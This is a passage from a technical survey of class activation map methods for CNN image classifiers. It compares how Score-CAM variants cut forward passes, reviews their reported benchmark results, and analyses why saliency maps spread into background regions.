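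In the prostate study, a high-stakes case, the faster method did better. Krebs and colleagues replaced occlusion with HiResCAM, a gradient method that needs a single forward pass, and cut the time for 87 slides from 3.3 days to two hours. When they removed the pixels that each map ranked highest, the network's score fell more for HiResCAM than for occlusion, which suggests that HiResCAM found more of the evidence the network used. A pathologist who reviewed the HiResCAM maps without seeing the occlusion maps confirmed that they picked out the cancer patterns, but also found that the method's sensitivity to two of those patterns produced many more false positives.

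## Ways to need fewer forward passes

Score-CAM runs the whole network once per channel, or 2,048 times for the last layer of ResNet-50. Some methods reduce this number by scoring only a selection of the channels, or by merging channels and scoring each group. Others change the activation maps inside the network, so that only the head has to run again. Eigen-CAM uses no class scores. Several of these methods need fewer passes because they use gradients, so they are no longer gradient-free.

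### Scoring fewer channels

The simplest way to reduce the number of forward passes is to leave out most of the channels. The software makes masks for only K of the C channels, scores the K masked images and adds up the activation maps of those K channels.

With a channel softmax, leaving channels out doesn't change the relative weights of those that remain, because the ratio of two weights, exp(s_i − s_j), depends only on their own scores. The shortened map is therefore the full Score-CAM map minus the contributions of the missing channels, up to a constant factor. If a few channels hold nearly all the weight, as often happens with logits, most of the others can be left out without harming the map. But the weights aren't known until the network has scored the channels, so each method needs a way to guess which ones matter using little computation.

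Faster Score-CAM keeps only the channels whose activation maps have the highest variance, which is the average squared difference between a map's cell values and their mean. Finding these channels takes no extra forward pass. Variance is only a guess at which channels matter, but it makes some sense. A channel with the same value in every cell has zero variance and can't show where anything is, while a channel with a strong, uneven response can greatly affect the finished map. The tf-keras-vis library offers the method through a setting for the number of channels.

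But a channel's variance doesn't depend on the target class. In the earlier dog example, the face, grass and sky channels each have a variance of 3, and the body channel has 2.7. If Faster Score-CAM kept three of the four, it would drop the body. With a channel softmax over logits, the map would change from 1, 0.39, 0.12, 0.08 to 1, 0, 0.05, 0.01. The dog's body, the second value, would disappear from the map even though it had the second-highest score.

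The scorecam-pytorch package has a similar option, CSKIP, which keeps K channels. Keeping 16 of the 512 channels in VGG-16 means 16 masked images instead of 512.

#### gScoreCAM

In *gScoreCAM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) use gradients to choose which channels to score. They wanted maps for CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a text. The version they used has 3,072 channels in its last convolutional layer. Their method runs the model forward once and backward once, averages the gradient over each channel, and keeps the 300 channels with the highest averages. It then discards the gradients and scores those 300 channels as Score-CAM would.

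This takes 301 forward passes and one backward pass, while Score-CAM takes 3,073 forward passes. On a 1080 Ti GPU, the time per map fell from 55.75 to 7.40 seconds, so a tenfold cut in passes made the method about 7.5 times as fast.

To measure quality, Chen and colleagues drew a box around the strongest region of each map and counted how often it overlapped sufficiently with the annotated object. They also varied the number of channels:

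| Channels scored | Box accuracy, ImageNet-v2 | Box accuracy, COCO |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with the highest gradients | 49.83% | 15.72% |
| 100 with the highest gradients | 54.97% | 19.25% |
| 300 with the highest gradients | 56.61% | 20.83% |
| 500 with the highest gradients | 57.38% | 20.89% |
| 300 at random | 55.12% | 18.55% |
| All 3,072 (Score-CAM) | 57.78% | 20.43% |

The COCO column is more useful because most ImageNet-v2 pictures have one object near the middle, and Chen and colleagues cite a result of 52.5% for a map that just highlights the centre of every image. On COCO, 300 well-chosen channels do as well as all 3,072, and using more than 300 gains almost nothing.

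Surprisingly, scoring 300 randomly chosen channels (the random row) keeps about nine tenths of Score-CAM's accuracy on COCO, with a tenth of the passes and no gradient. Much of the saving evidently comes from redundancy among the channels, and using the gradient to choose channels adds about two points. Any selection rule, including variance, should have to beat a random choice. Chen and colleagues' published comparison of selection rules covers only three ways of averaging gradients, so it doesn't show whether variance would.

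The cut also made gScoreCAM better than Score-CAM on small objects and in pictures with four or more kinds of object, but worse on large objects. The new parameter, k, worked without retuning on a smaller version of CLIP with 2,560 channels, where gScoreCAM scored 22.17% on COCO and Score-CAM scored 21.31%.

Chen and colleagues also ran the equal-weights control that the Score-CAM paper lacks. They measured each activation map's overlap with the annotated object, then averaged these overlaps using each method's channel weights. Equal weights gave 0.038, Grad-CAM's weights 0.039, Score-CAM's 0.088 and gScoreCAM's 0.094. So, at least on CLIP, weighting channels by the scores of masked images favors channels that respond to the object. It is unclear how far this carries over to ordinary classifiers, because Grad-CAM does unusually badly on CLIP.

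### Scoring groups of channels

Another way to save passes is to merge channels before scoring them. The best-tested method of this kind comes from Zhang, Rao and Yang (2021), in *Group-CAM*. Its steps are:

1. Run the network forward and partly backward, and compute a Grad-CAM weight for every channel.
2. Multiply each activation map by its weight and split the channels into G groups of neighbours. With G = 32, each group in ResNet-50 has 64 channels.
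3. Add up the weighted maps within each group and apply the ReLU.
4. Set the lowest 70% of the cells to zero, rescale the rest to lie between 0 and 1, and enlarge the result to make a mask.
5. Apply the mask to the image, filling the hidden parts with a heavily blurred copy of the picture.
6. Score the result, subtract the score of the fully blurred image, and use the difference as the weight of the group's mask.
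7. Add up the weighted masks and apply the ReLU.

After the first forward pass and the partial backward pass, this takes 32 passes for the groups and one for the blurred image. The method has no channel softmax, so the baseline score doesn't cancel and the software has to compute it.

Group-CAM groups adjacent channels, although Dekdegue and colleagues describe it as grouping similar activation maps. The order of channels in an ordinary convolutional layer is arbitrary, so a group of 64 is close to a random sample, and its sum should look like a rough Grad-CAM map. With a single group and no removal of weak cells, the method becomes Grad-CAM, as Zhang and colleagues note. It makes more sense to think of Group-CAM as a correction to Grad-CAM than as an approximation of Score-CAM.

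Zhang and colleagues varied G, the number of groups, on 5,000 ImageNet images and subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score. The difference was 50.51 with one group, 53.07 with four, 54.17 with 32 and 54.56 with 256, so most of the gain came from going from one group to four. Some of the gain may not come from the scoring, because step 4 gives every group the same peak value, which changes the sum even if all the groups get equal scores. The other new parameter is the share of cells set to zero in step 4. The result was stable up to 70% and fell quickly beyond that.

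The reported speed-ups differ widely:

| Test | Network | Score-CAM, seconds | Group-CAM, seconds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 2.46 | 0.09 | 27 |
| Dekdegue and colleagues | ResNet-50 for the main results | 4.036 | 0.498 | 8 |
| Chen and colleagues | CLIP | 55.75 | 1.99 | 28 |

Based on the number of passes alone, the ratio for ResNet-50 would be about 60. But Score-CAM's thousands of masked images use a graphics card efficiently, while the first passes and preparing the masks take a larger share of the time when there are only 32 images to score.

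On ImageNet, Group-CAM uses fewer forward passes than Score-CAM with no measurable overall loss in map quality. Zhang and colleagues tested VGG-19 on the full validation set and found an insertion minus deletion score of 44.5 for Group-CAM, 43.6 for Score-CAM and 40.2 for Grad-CAM. Group-CAM was better than Score-CAM on insertion but slightly worse on deletion (12.3 against 11.5), although they write that it ranked ahead of every method but one on deletion. Dekdegue and colleagues found a slightly better Average Drop for Group-CAM (19.29%) than for Score-CAM (20.13%).

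Group-CAM does worse than Score-CAM in other tests. Dekdegue and colleagues measured an insertion-minus-deletion score of 50.36 for Group-CAM and 55.71 for Score-CAM on PASCAL VOC, and 42.34 and 47.27 on PlantVillage images of diseased plants. On CLIP, Chen and colleagues found a box accuracy on COCO of 13.06% for Group-CAM and 20.43% for Score-CAM. With the smaller version of CLIP, Group-CAM's accuracy fell to 1.29%. This is probably because Group-CAM builds its masks from Grad-CAM weights, and Grad-CAM itself reached only about 10–12% on COCO with these models. Later scoring cannot restore a channel to which the gradient gave no weight.

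#### Clusters and recursive groups

Cluster-CAM, by Feng and colleagues, uses no gradients and groups channels with similar activation maps. It scores clusters instead of single channels, so the number of forward passes depends on the number of clusters, which becomes the new parameter. It then builds two maps from the clusters, called the cognition base and the cognition scissors, and merges them into the final map. Eshghi and colleagues warn that the result depends on the quality of the clustering.

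It is better to group channels by the similarity of their activation maps than by their position in the layer. Channels with nearly the same map produce nearly the same mask, so Score-CAM would give them nearly the same score, and one forward pass can score them all. The approximation is worst when the channels in a cluster differ, because the cluster's mask then outlines a region that doesn't match any single channel's map.

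According to Eshghi and colleagues, Ablation-CAM++ groups activation maps recursively to reduce the number of removals, but this can smooth away fine detail. Removing several channels at once could also reveal evidence they share, as with the two face channels in the earlier example, if both are in the same group.

Grouping saves a lot of time only if the software reruns the whole network for each removal, because rerunning just the head is already fast.

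FD-CAM, by Li and colleagues, also tests groups of channels, but it doesn't save any passes. Every channel has its own group and each group needs two tests, so VGG-16 needs 1,024 runs of the head instead of Ablation-CAM's 512, plus the backward pass for the Grad-CAM weights. Grouping reduces the number of passes only if many channels share one test.

### Rerunning only the head

A method that changes the activation maps can cache them after the first pass and start each later pass from the cached maps. The layers before the chosen one would produce the same output every time, so skipping them doesn't change the finished map, and caching adds no parameter to set.

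Caching works for Ablation-CAM but not for Score-CAM, SS-CAM or IS-CAM. Those three methods mask the input, which changes the pixels, so every layer has to process the new image.

Caching the activation maps of ResNet-50's last layer takes 0.4 MB of memory, so 2,048 copies, each with one channel removed, would fill 0.8 GB. Because the head begins with average pooling, the software can instead store the 2,048 channel averages and set one of them to zero in each copy, which takes only 17 MB.

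#### Recipro-CAM

Byun and Lee (2022), in *Recipro-CAM*, combine caching with a smaller number of tests. ResNet-50's last layer has 2,048 channels but only 7 × 7 positions, so testing positions takes 49 runs of the head:

1. Run the network and store the activation maps.
2. Choose one position, keep its values in all the channels, and set every other position to zero.
3. Run the head and read the probability of the target class.
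4. Write this probability into the map at the chosen position.
5. Repeat for every position, then rescale the map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, and enlarge it.

Recipro-CAM uses no channel weights, so it doesn't follow the common formula. Byun and Lee measured an average of 13.8 milliseconds per map over 1,000 images, compared with 16.0 for Grad-CAM, which needs a backward pass, and 2,039.7 for Score-CAM. Recipro-CAM was about 148 times as fast as Score-CAM.

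On ResNet-50, it turns out that even the 49 runs are unnecessary. The head averages each channel over Z = 49 cells and applies one linear layer. If only the cell (i,j) is left, the average of channel k is A_k(i,j)/Z, and the logit becomes

z_c = (1/Z) Σ_k w_k A_k(i,j) + bias

The sum equals the original CAM's value at that cell, so software could compute all 49 logits from the first pass and the stored weights w_k, then apply the softmax over classes at each position.

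The softmax does change the map. Dividing by 49 usually leaves the logits of all 1,000 classes close together, so every probability stays near 0.001. In that range a softmax is almost linear, and after rescaling, the map is roughly the target class's original CAM minus the average original CAM over all classes. The subtraction removes any quantity that the network adds to every logit, so Lerma and Lucas's objection to using logits no longer applies.

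With a deeper head such as VGG-16's, the shortcut doesn't work and Recipro-CAM gives something new. But it misses evidence that counts only when two positions are active together, just as methods that keep one channel at a time miss evidence shared between two channels. It also gives the head activation maps that are almost entirely zero. *DecomCAM* (2024) found Ablation-CAM to be an outlier on CLIP and suggests that zeroing activation maps may be poorly suited to large pretrained models of this kind. Recipro-CAM zeroes far more than Ablation-CAM does.

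Byun and Lee tested their method on the full ImageNet validation set and compared it with Poppi's published figures for the older methods. The last row of the table is ADCC, a combined score that Poppi proposed. It is higher when the Average Drop is low, when the map stays the same if the method runs again on the masked image, and when the map covers little of the picture.

| Measure | VGG-16, Score-CAM | VGG-16, Recipro-CAM | ResNet-50, Score-CAM | ResNet-50, Recipro-CAM |
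|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Drop (lower is better) | 26.13% | 21.51% | 8.61% | 15.69% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 47.00% | 46.88% | 54.16% | 55.39% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 9.52% | 9.50% | 13.33% | 13.34% |
| ADCC (higher is better) | 81.66% | 80.27% | 78.14% | 80.84% |

Recipro-CAM and Score-CAM have nearly equal insertion and deletion scores on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Average Drop favours Recipro-CAM on VGG-16 and Score-CAM on ResNet-50, while ADCC favours the other method in each case. Recipro-CAM is two orders of magnitude faster, with no consistent loss of quality on these measures.

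On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM also reduces to the original CAM, yet its Average Drop in the same table of results is 32.99%, twice that of Recipro-CAM. Much of this gap probably comes from the last step. Grad-CAM's ReLU sets every negative cell to zero, while Recipro-CAM's rescaling zeroes only the lowest cell, so Recipro-CAM keeps more of the image in the test.

Recipro-CAM adds no hyperparameters, but the choice of layer matters more than it does for Score-CAM. One stage earlier in ResNet-50, the activation maps are 14 × 14, so producing a finer map takes 196 runs through the network's whole last stage, about as much computation as 40 full passes. At the last layer, each cell of the map corresponds to a 32 × 32 pixel square but draws on a much larger part of the image. Byun and Lee rely on this larger area because a single position has to contain enough information for the head to recognize a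 class.

Pham (2023), in *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability*, calls Recipro-CAM the state of the art but lists "Not reproducible" as its limitation. However, Byun and Lee link to public code.

### Maps without separate channel scores

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, need no further passes because their method never looks at a class score. It takes the pattern that the activation maps have most in common:

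1. Run the network and arrange the activation maps in a table with one row per position and one column per channel. For ResNet-50, the table has 49 rows and 2,048 columns.
2. Find the first principal component, the set of channel weights (with squares adding up to one) for which the weighted sum of the activation maps is strongest.
3. Use that weighted sum as the map.

If A is the table and v is the first component, the map is A v. The weight α_k in the common formula is therefore v_k, which is computed from the activation maps alone.

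In the dog example, if each channel's mean is not subtracted first, the component gives the body channel a relative weight of 1, the face 0.40, and the grass and sky 0.20 each. The resulting map is 1 for the body, 0.72 for the face, and 0.36 for both the grass and the sky. The body scores highest because its channel has the largest values and overlaps with all the others. The grass and the sky get equal values even though their dog logits were 2 and 0, and the map for "cat" would be the same as the map for "dog".

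Bany Muhammad and Yeasin present this as an advantage, since the map remains usable when the fully connected layers misclassify the image. That is reasonable for finding the main object in a picture, but the map is inadequate as an explanation of a class score, because it would stay the same if someone replaced the head. Omae and Takahashi also point out that Eigen-CAM does not reflect the contribution to the prediction.

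Training a module beforehand makes it possible to produce a map for a particular class in a single forward pass. *Learning Visual Explanations for DCNN-Based Image Classifiers Using an Attention Mechanism* (2022) adds a small trainable module to a network whose own parameters stay fixed. During training, the module's maps mask either the image or the activation maps, so it learns to find the regions that explain the network's output. This replaces the extra forward passes for each image with a training run for each network, but the explanation then also depends on how well the module was trained.

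Opti-CAM still masks the image but doesn't score channels one by one. It starts with a set of channel weights, builds the map, masks the image with it and reads the target class's score. It then uses a backward pass to work out how to change all the weights at once to raise that score. It repeats this process for a fixed number of steps, so the number of passes doesn't depend on the number of channels. Each step takes one forward and one full backward pass, which together need about as much arithmetic as two forward passes if the software skips the gradients for the network's own parameters.

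With 100 steps, Opti-CAM takes about as much computation as 200 forward passes, a tenth of what Score-CAM needs on ResNet-50. But each step depends on the one before, so the steps for a single image can't run as a batch on the graphics card, and running time will fall by less than the amount of computation. The method also adds two parameters, the number of steps and their size. Opti-CAM directly raises the score of the masked image, which is close to what Average Drop measures, so a good Average Drop result is weaker evidence for Opti-CAM than for other methods.

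### ResNet-50 by every route

The table below shows the computation needed for one map from the last layer of ResNet-50, which has 2,048 channels and 49 positions. Each forward pass takes 4.1 billion multiply-adds, and the totals include the first pass. If a method needs a setting, the table uses the published default where there is one and an example value otherwise. Of the example values, 64 of 2,048 channels is the same fraction as 16 of 512, and 32 clusters matches the number of groups in Group-CAM.

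| Method | Work after the first pass | Billions of multiply-adds | New parameter | Gradient-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 2,048 full passes | 8,400 | – | Yes |
| gScoreCAM, 300 channels | 300 full passes, 1 partial backward | 1,230 | Number of channels | No |
| Opti-CAM, 100 steps | 100 full passes, 100 full backward | 820 | Number and size of steps | No |
| Faster Score-CAM or CSKIP, 64 channels | 64 full passes | 270 | Number of channels | Yes |
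| Group-CAM, 32 groups | 33 full passes, 1 partial backward | 140 | Number of groups, share of cells removed | No |
| Cluster-CAM, 32 clusters | About 32 full passes | 140 | Number of clusters | Yes |
| FD-CAM | 4,096 head runs, 1 partial backward | 13 | Size of the similarity group | No |
| Ablation-CAM with caching | 2,048 head runs | 8 | – | Yes |
| Ablation-CAM++ with caching | Fewer than 2,048 head runs | 4 to 8 | Grouping | Yes |
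| Recipro-CAM | 49 head runs | 4.2 | – | Yes |
| Eigen-CAM | None | 4.1 | – | Yes |

Moving the test inside the network saves far more computation than reducing the number of masks. Even FD-CAM, which doubles the number of tests, needs less than a tenth of Group-CAM's arithmetic. The saving is this large because ResNet-50's head is small. It is smaller for earlier layers, where more of the network has to run again.

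Some users have no access to gradients. Byun and Lee point out that networks in deployment formats such as ONNX and OpenVINO don't provide them. gScoreCAM, Group-CAM, FD-CAM and Opti-CAM need gradients, so they can't run on such networks. The gradient-free methods need only a way to read the activation maps and, for the cached methods, a way to feed altered maps into the head.

Others avoided gradients because of saturation, which the four methods handle differently. gScoreCAM uses the gradient only to choose channels, so a saturated channel still gets a proper score if it is selected, but gets none if it ranks too low. Group-CAM leaves a channel with zero gradient out of every mask. FD-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM weight by a factor based on the removal scores, so a large score can raise the weight of a channel with a weak gradient only by a limited amount. Opti-CAM computes its gradients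 at many different masked images, and a channel that is saturated in the full image may well respond in some of them.

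## ReLU, positive weights and maps that spread over the image

Wang, Naidu and colleagues developed SS-CAM after seeing Score-CAM's map of a bull mastiff spread well past the dog. They describe that map as noisy, "probably due to ReLU non-linearity", but this is a conjecture based on a single figure. They never change or remove a ReLU to see whether the map improves, and SS-CAM keeps every ReLU.

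They also don't specify which ReLU they mean. VGG-16 has one after every convolutional layer, and the formula for the map ends with another. In the Score-CAM paper, Wang and colleagues blame the flat part of the ReLU for noisy gradients, but that can't explain a noisy Score-CAM map, because Score-CAM uses no gradients. A more plausible link is that ReLUs set negative values to zero, which leaves no negative terms in the sum to cancel the background.

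### Where the minus signs go

In most versions of Score-CAM, no term in the final sum is negative. The activation maps have passed through a ReLU, and the channel weights are positive whether they come from a softmax over the channels or directly from the class probability.

The outer ReLU is then redundant, as noted earlier, so it can't make the map spread. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that it is redundant in Opti-CAM too.

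The outer ReLU matters when weights can be negative. This is the case in Grad-CAM, and its maps located objects less accurately without the ReLU. The formula in the SS-CAM paper also allows negative weights, because it subtracts a baseline score and has no softmax over the channels. If the bull mastiff map was computed with that formula, the outer ReLU may have removed part of the map.

With positive weights, the map is above zero wherever any channel is active. Suppose each of the 512 channels in VGG-16's last convolutional layer is active in only 5% of cells, independently of the others. The chance that all 512 are zero in a given cell is 0.95^512, or about four in a trillion. Real channels are not independent, but a cell with no active channel must still be rare. How noticeable these positive values are depends on their size relative to the map's peak.

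### Two channels, with and without a minus sign

Suppose an object channel has the value 4 in the object cell, a background channel has the value 3 in the background cell, and both are zero elsewhere. The table shows the map for three pairs of weights. The last column shows the map divided by its largest value.

| Weights of object and background channels | Sum in the object cell | Sum in the background cell | Finished map |
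|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1, 0.50 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 3.8 | 0.15 | 1, 0.04 |
| 0.6 and −0.4 | 2.4 | −1.2 | 1, 0 |

In the first row, the background keeps half the brightness of the object. In the last row, the negative weight pushes the background below zero and the outer ReLU sets it to zero. The middle row shows that positive weights can still give a concentrated map if they differ enough. A channel softmax produces weights of 0.95 and 0.05 when the two logits differ by about 2.9, which leaves the background barely visible. When the logits differ by only 0.4, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the background stays bright.

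When channels overlap, a negative weight on the background channel also lowers the object's value. Suppose the background channel has the value 3 in both cells. With weights of 0.6 for the object channel and 0.4 for the background channel, the object cell is 3.6 and the background cell is 1.2. If the background weight is −0.4 instead, the background cell falls to −1.2, which ReLU sets to zero, but the object cell also falls to 1.2, a third of its earlier value.

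Trained networks rely on some features suppressing others. *Inferring the Class Conditional Response Map for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2021) notes that ReLU outputs are never negative, so one feature can suppress another only through negative weights and batch normalization, which rescales and shifts each channel. A map with only positive weights therefore cannot show that a channel counted against the class.

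### Whether negative weights would help

Restoring the signs may not fix the problem. One reason is that the sign of a weight is partly arbitrary in a network trained with a softmax over classes, which Oh and Noh call sign collapse. Suppose the head gives a grass channel a weight of 0.2 for "dog" and 0.5 for "cat". Subtracting 0.3 from both gives −0.1 and 0.2. For any image, both logits fall by the same amount, so the class probabilities don't change. But in the original CAM, the grass channel now subtracts from the dog map instead of adding to it.

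To avoid this, Oh and Noh train a second copy of the head that makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class. The signs of its weights are meaningful, but the maps usually located objects better after Oh and Noh set the negative weights to zero. The table gives their ImageNet results as the percentage of images where a box drawn around the strong part of the map overlaps the annotated box by at least a threshold amount, averaged over three thresholds.

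| Network and method | Negative weights kept | Negative weights set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CAM | 55.24% | 60.25% |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 58.45% | 60.17% |
| ResNet-50, CAM | 55.78% | 64.73% |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 56.31% | 57.98% |

The gain is not universal, since accuracy for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 fell slightly, from 54.60% to 53.61%, at the usual overlap threshold of one half. The result also doesn't fully support a channel softmax, because a softmax gives a channel with a negative effect a small positive weight, whereas Oh and Noh drop the channel.

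A likely reason for the gain is that channels with negative weights are often active on the object itself. Yasuki and Taki (2024), in *CAM Back Again*, explain that when such channels respond to less distinctive parts of an object, such as a bird's body, the subtraction leaves only the most distinctive part, such as its head. They built separate maps from the positive-weight and the negative-weight channels of three recent networks with large filters, and measured how often each map located the object in ImageNet pictures:

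| Network | Positive-weight channels only | Negative-weight channels only |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| SLaK | 55.5% | 54.5% |
| RepLKNet | 60.1% | 7.4% |

In ConvNeXt and SLaK, channels with negative weights for the class outline the object as well as channels with positive weights do. Subtracting them would dim the object at least as much as the background. In RepLKNet, fewer of the negative-weight channels are active, so there is less to subtract. Yasuki and Taki did not run this comparison on VGG-16, and the result could be different there.

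Signed weights don't prevent diffuse maps either. *MinMaxCAM* (2021) reports that maps from the original CAM sometimes cover the whole image on certain networks. This may be partly because the paper's version of CAM has no outer ReLU. That version subtracts the map's lowest value and divides by the range, so a negative cell stays visible unless it has the lowest value.

### Layers without a ReLU

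Activation maps can contain negative values if a user selects the output of a convolution before its ReLU, or if the network uses an activation function that can output negative values. Positive weights can then produce negative sums, which the outer ReLU sets to zero.

If a ReLU follows, it replaces these negative values with zero before the head receives them, so a map that subtracts them is cancelling evidence with numbers that played no part in the score. The problem is worse when a channel has a negative weight. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, observe that one negative weight reverses the sign of every cell in an activation map. The channel's most negative responses then become the brightest parts of its contribution.

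The masks also change. If a channel's values run from −6 to 2, Score-CAM's rescaling maps −6 to 0 and 2 to 1, so a value of zero becomes 0.75, and a region where the channel did not respond keeps three quarters of its contrast. A single strongly negative cell can therefore produce a mask that leaves nearly the whole photograph visible, and the masked image will probably score well whatever the channel detects.

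### Stretched masks and ScoreCAM++

Even after a ReLU, min-max rescaling turns a barely active channel into a full-strength mask. The channel can then get a large weight if the region it highlights happens to contain the target object.

One such channel adds little to the map because the final sum uses its original values. Stretching can therefore raise a faint background only through many channels at once. With equal weights, a hundred channels with values near 0.1 in the same place contribute as much as one channel with a value of 10.

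ScoreCAM++ changes the rescaling. Mitra, Sukul and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable or Deceptive?*, argue that min-max rescaling separates important and unimportant regions poorly, and they replace it with the hyperbolic tangent:

tanh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x)) / (e^x + e^(−x))

This function barely changes numbers near zero, but it maps large positive numbers close to 1 and large negative numbers close to −1. The next table compares the two kinds of mask for three invented channels with four cells each.

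| Activation map | Min-max mask | tanh mask |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 | 0, 0.2, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 |
| 0, 1, 2.5, 5 | 0, 0.2, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.76, 0.99, 1.00 |
| −5, 0, 1, 5 (no ReLU) | 0, 0.5, 0.6, 1 | −1, 0, 0.76, 1.00 |

The faint channel in the first row now gets a nearly blank mask, which fixes the stretching. In the second row, tanh makes the mask broader, because every value above about 2 comes out close to 1. Whether a value counts as low depends on the scale of the layer, so the same function can hide much of the image in one network and almost nothing in another. In the third row, the negative cell gets a mask value of −1, which shows the region as a photographic negative at full contrast instead of hiding it.

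ScoreCAM++ also applies tanh to the activation maps in the final sum, which can brighten the background. In the two-channel example, tanh changes the object value from 4 to 0.999 and the background value from 3 to 0.995. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the background rises from half of the maximum to two thirds.

The printed formula for ScoreCAM++'s weights can't be quite right. It subtracts the full photograph's score from each masked image's score and applies no softmax across channels. Most masked images score lower than the photograph, so most weights would be negative, and after a ReLU layer the map would often be blank. A diagram in the paper shows the channels weighted by the scores themselves, which is probably what the code does. If those scores are probabilities, the weights are all positive and ScoreCAM++ has no more cancellation than Score-CAM.

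The reported improvements are large:

| Images and network | Average Drop, Score-CAM | Average Drop, ScoreCAM++ | Average Increase, Score-CAM | Average Increase, ScoreCAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 8.48% | 4.17% | 31.15% | 43.75% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 12.75% | 7.28% | 26.75% | 38.25% |
| Cats and dogs, ResNet-18 | 6.89% | 3.29% | 39.25% | 50.25% |
| Cats and dogs, VGG-19 | 7.33% | 3.24% | 47.05% | 60.95% |
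| ImageNet, vision transformer | 19.31% | 6.52% | 29.75% | 36.35% |

Better masks explain only part of this. When Mitra and colleagues used tanh for the masks alone, the Average Drop on VGG-19 was 9.76%. Applying tanh to the final sum as well lowered it to 4.28%. So the larger improvement came from flattening the strong values in the map, which leaves more of the photograph visible when the test multiplies the image by the map. The results also vary between experiments. The complete method's Average Drop is 7.28% in the main results but about 4.3% in the follow-up experiments, which use the same network and image collection. That difference is more than half of the method's lead over Score-CAM.

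Another of their experiments casts doubt on whether suppressing weak values is what matters. When they tried other functions in place of tanh, the sigmoid came second, with an Average Drop of 6.04%. A sigmoid turns zero into 0.5, so after a ReLU layer its masks keep at least half of every pixel's contrast, even in unimportant regions.

Mitra and colleagues write that their maps are not necessarily sparser than others, and they deny that larger maps automatically score better. They cite Augmented Grad-CAM++, which highlights larger regions but has a poor Average Drop. However, when they removed the highlighted parts of the image and measured how far the logit fell, ScoreCAM++ had the largest fall (9.65) and Augmented Grad-CAM++ the second largest (9.08), while Score-CAM's was 7.89. Removing a larger region would naturally lower the logit more. None of these tests measures how much of the map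 lies outside the object, so they don't show whether ScoreCAM++ fixes the spread that Wang, Naidu and colleagues complained about.

### A network blind to the bottom of the picture

It is usually impossible to prove that a highlighted background is a mistake, because the network may have used it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues avoided this problem by building a network that cannot use part of the image. They started from a design like VGG-16, whose last convolutional layer has 14 × 14 cells, and removed the pooling step after that layer. They kept every connection from the lowest nine rows of cells to the head at zero while training the network on ImageNet. It classified 66.5% of the validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the restriction.

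Only the bottom 54 of the photograph's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, have no effect on the score, even though nine of the 14 rows of cells are disconnected. Each cell draws on a large area of the image, so the five rows that remain connected receive information from further down.

The test used two sets of 100 pictures, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class at the bottom. The researchers made one set by splicing photographs and the other with an image generator. For each map they calculated

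μ = 100 × √(sum of squared values in the bottom 54 rows) / √(sum of squared values in the whole map)

A perfect map scores zero. A uniform map with the value v everywhere scores

100 × √(54 × 224 × v²) / √(224 × 224 × v²) = 100 × √(54/224) ≈ 49

so 49, and not 24, is the score of a map that carries no information about location.

| Method | Channel weights | Spliced photographs | Generated pictures |
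|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | Positive | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | Positive or negative | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | Positive or negative | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Positive | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | Positive | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | Independent of the class | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | A separate weight for each cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Dividing a score by 49 gives the blind region's brightness relative to the whole map. For Score-CAM this is about 40%, measured by the root mean square, far too bright for a region that had no influence. Eigen-CAM's maps are slightly brighter in the blind region than elsewhere. The order of the first three methods means little, because scores varied by roughly 10 points or more from picture to picture.

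These results count against the idea that positive weights are the main cause of the spread. Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM both allow negative weights, yet they highlighted the blind region about as much as Score-CAM did, so the fault doesn't require positive weights. Grad-CAM++ and Opti-CAM, which have positive weights, highlighted the region more. A lack of cancellation may therefore add to the problem in some methods, but it isn't enough to predict how large the fault will be.

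Taimeskhanov and colleagues attribute the fault to using one weight for a whole channel. A convolutional filter slides over the entire image, so a channel that detects fur responds to both the upper and the lower animal. The head doesn't use the lower response, but the upper response raises the score, so the channel gets a positive weight. That weight multiplies the whole activation map, including the part the head doesn't use. A more accurate weight wouldn't help, because the two places need different weights.

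They also prove that the fault can appear before any training. Their theorem covers Grad-CAM on a simple network with one convolutional layer, random weights and a head disconnected from the lower half of the picture. With more than 20 filters, the map's expected value in the lower half is positive wherever the picture isn't black. Here the outer ReLU is partly responsible. The random weighted sum is as likely to be negative as positive, and the ReLU sets only the negative values to zero, so the average is positive. This is weak evidence about Score-CAM in a trained network, where the outer ReLU often has no negative values to remove.

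The experiment is a deliberately severe test because it puts a second animal where the network can't use it. It also depends on a head that treats positions differently. A head that averages each channel and applies one linear layer, as in ResNet-50, uses every position of the last layer in the same way, so a single weight per channel is exactly right. The fault therefore concerns networks with deeper heads, such as VGG-16, and maps drawn from earlier layers.

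### One weight for each cell

HiResCAM, the gradient method that Krebs and colleagues used on prostate slides, comes from Draelos and Carin. It doesn't average the gradient over the channel. Each cell is multiplied by its own gradient instead:

map = ReLU( Σ_k (∂z_c/∂A_k) ⊙ A_k )

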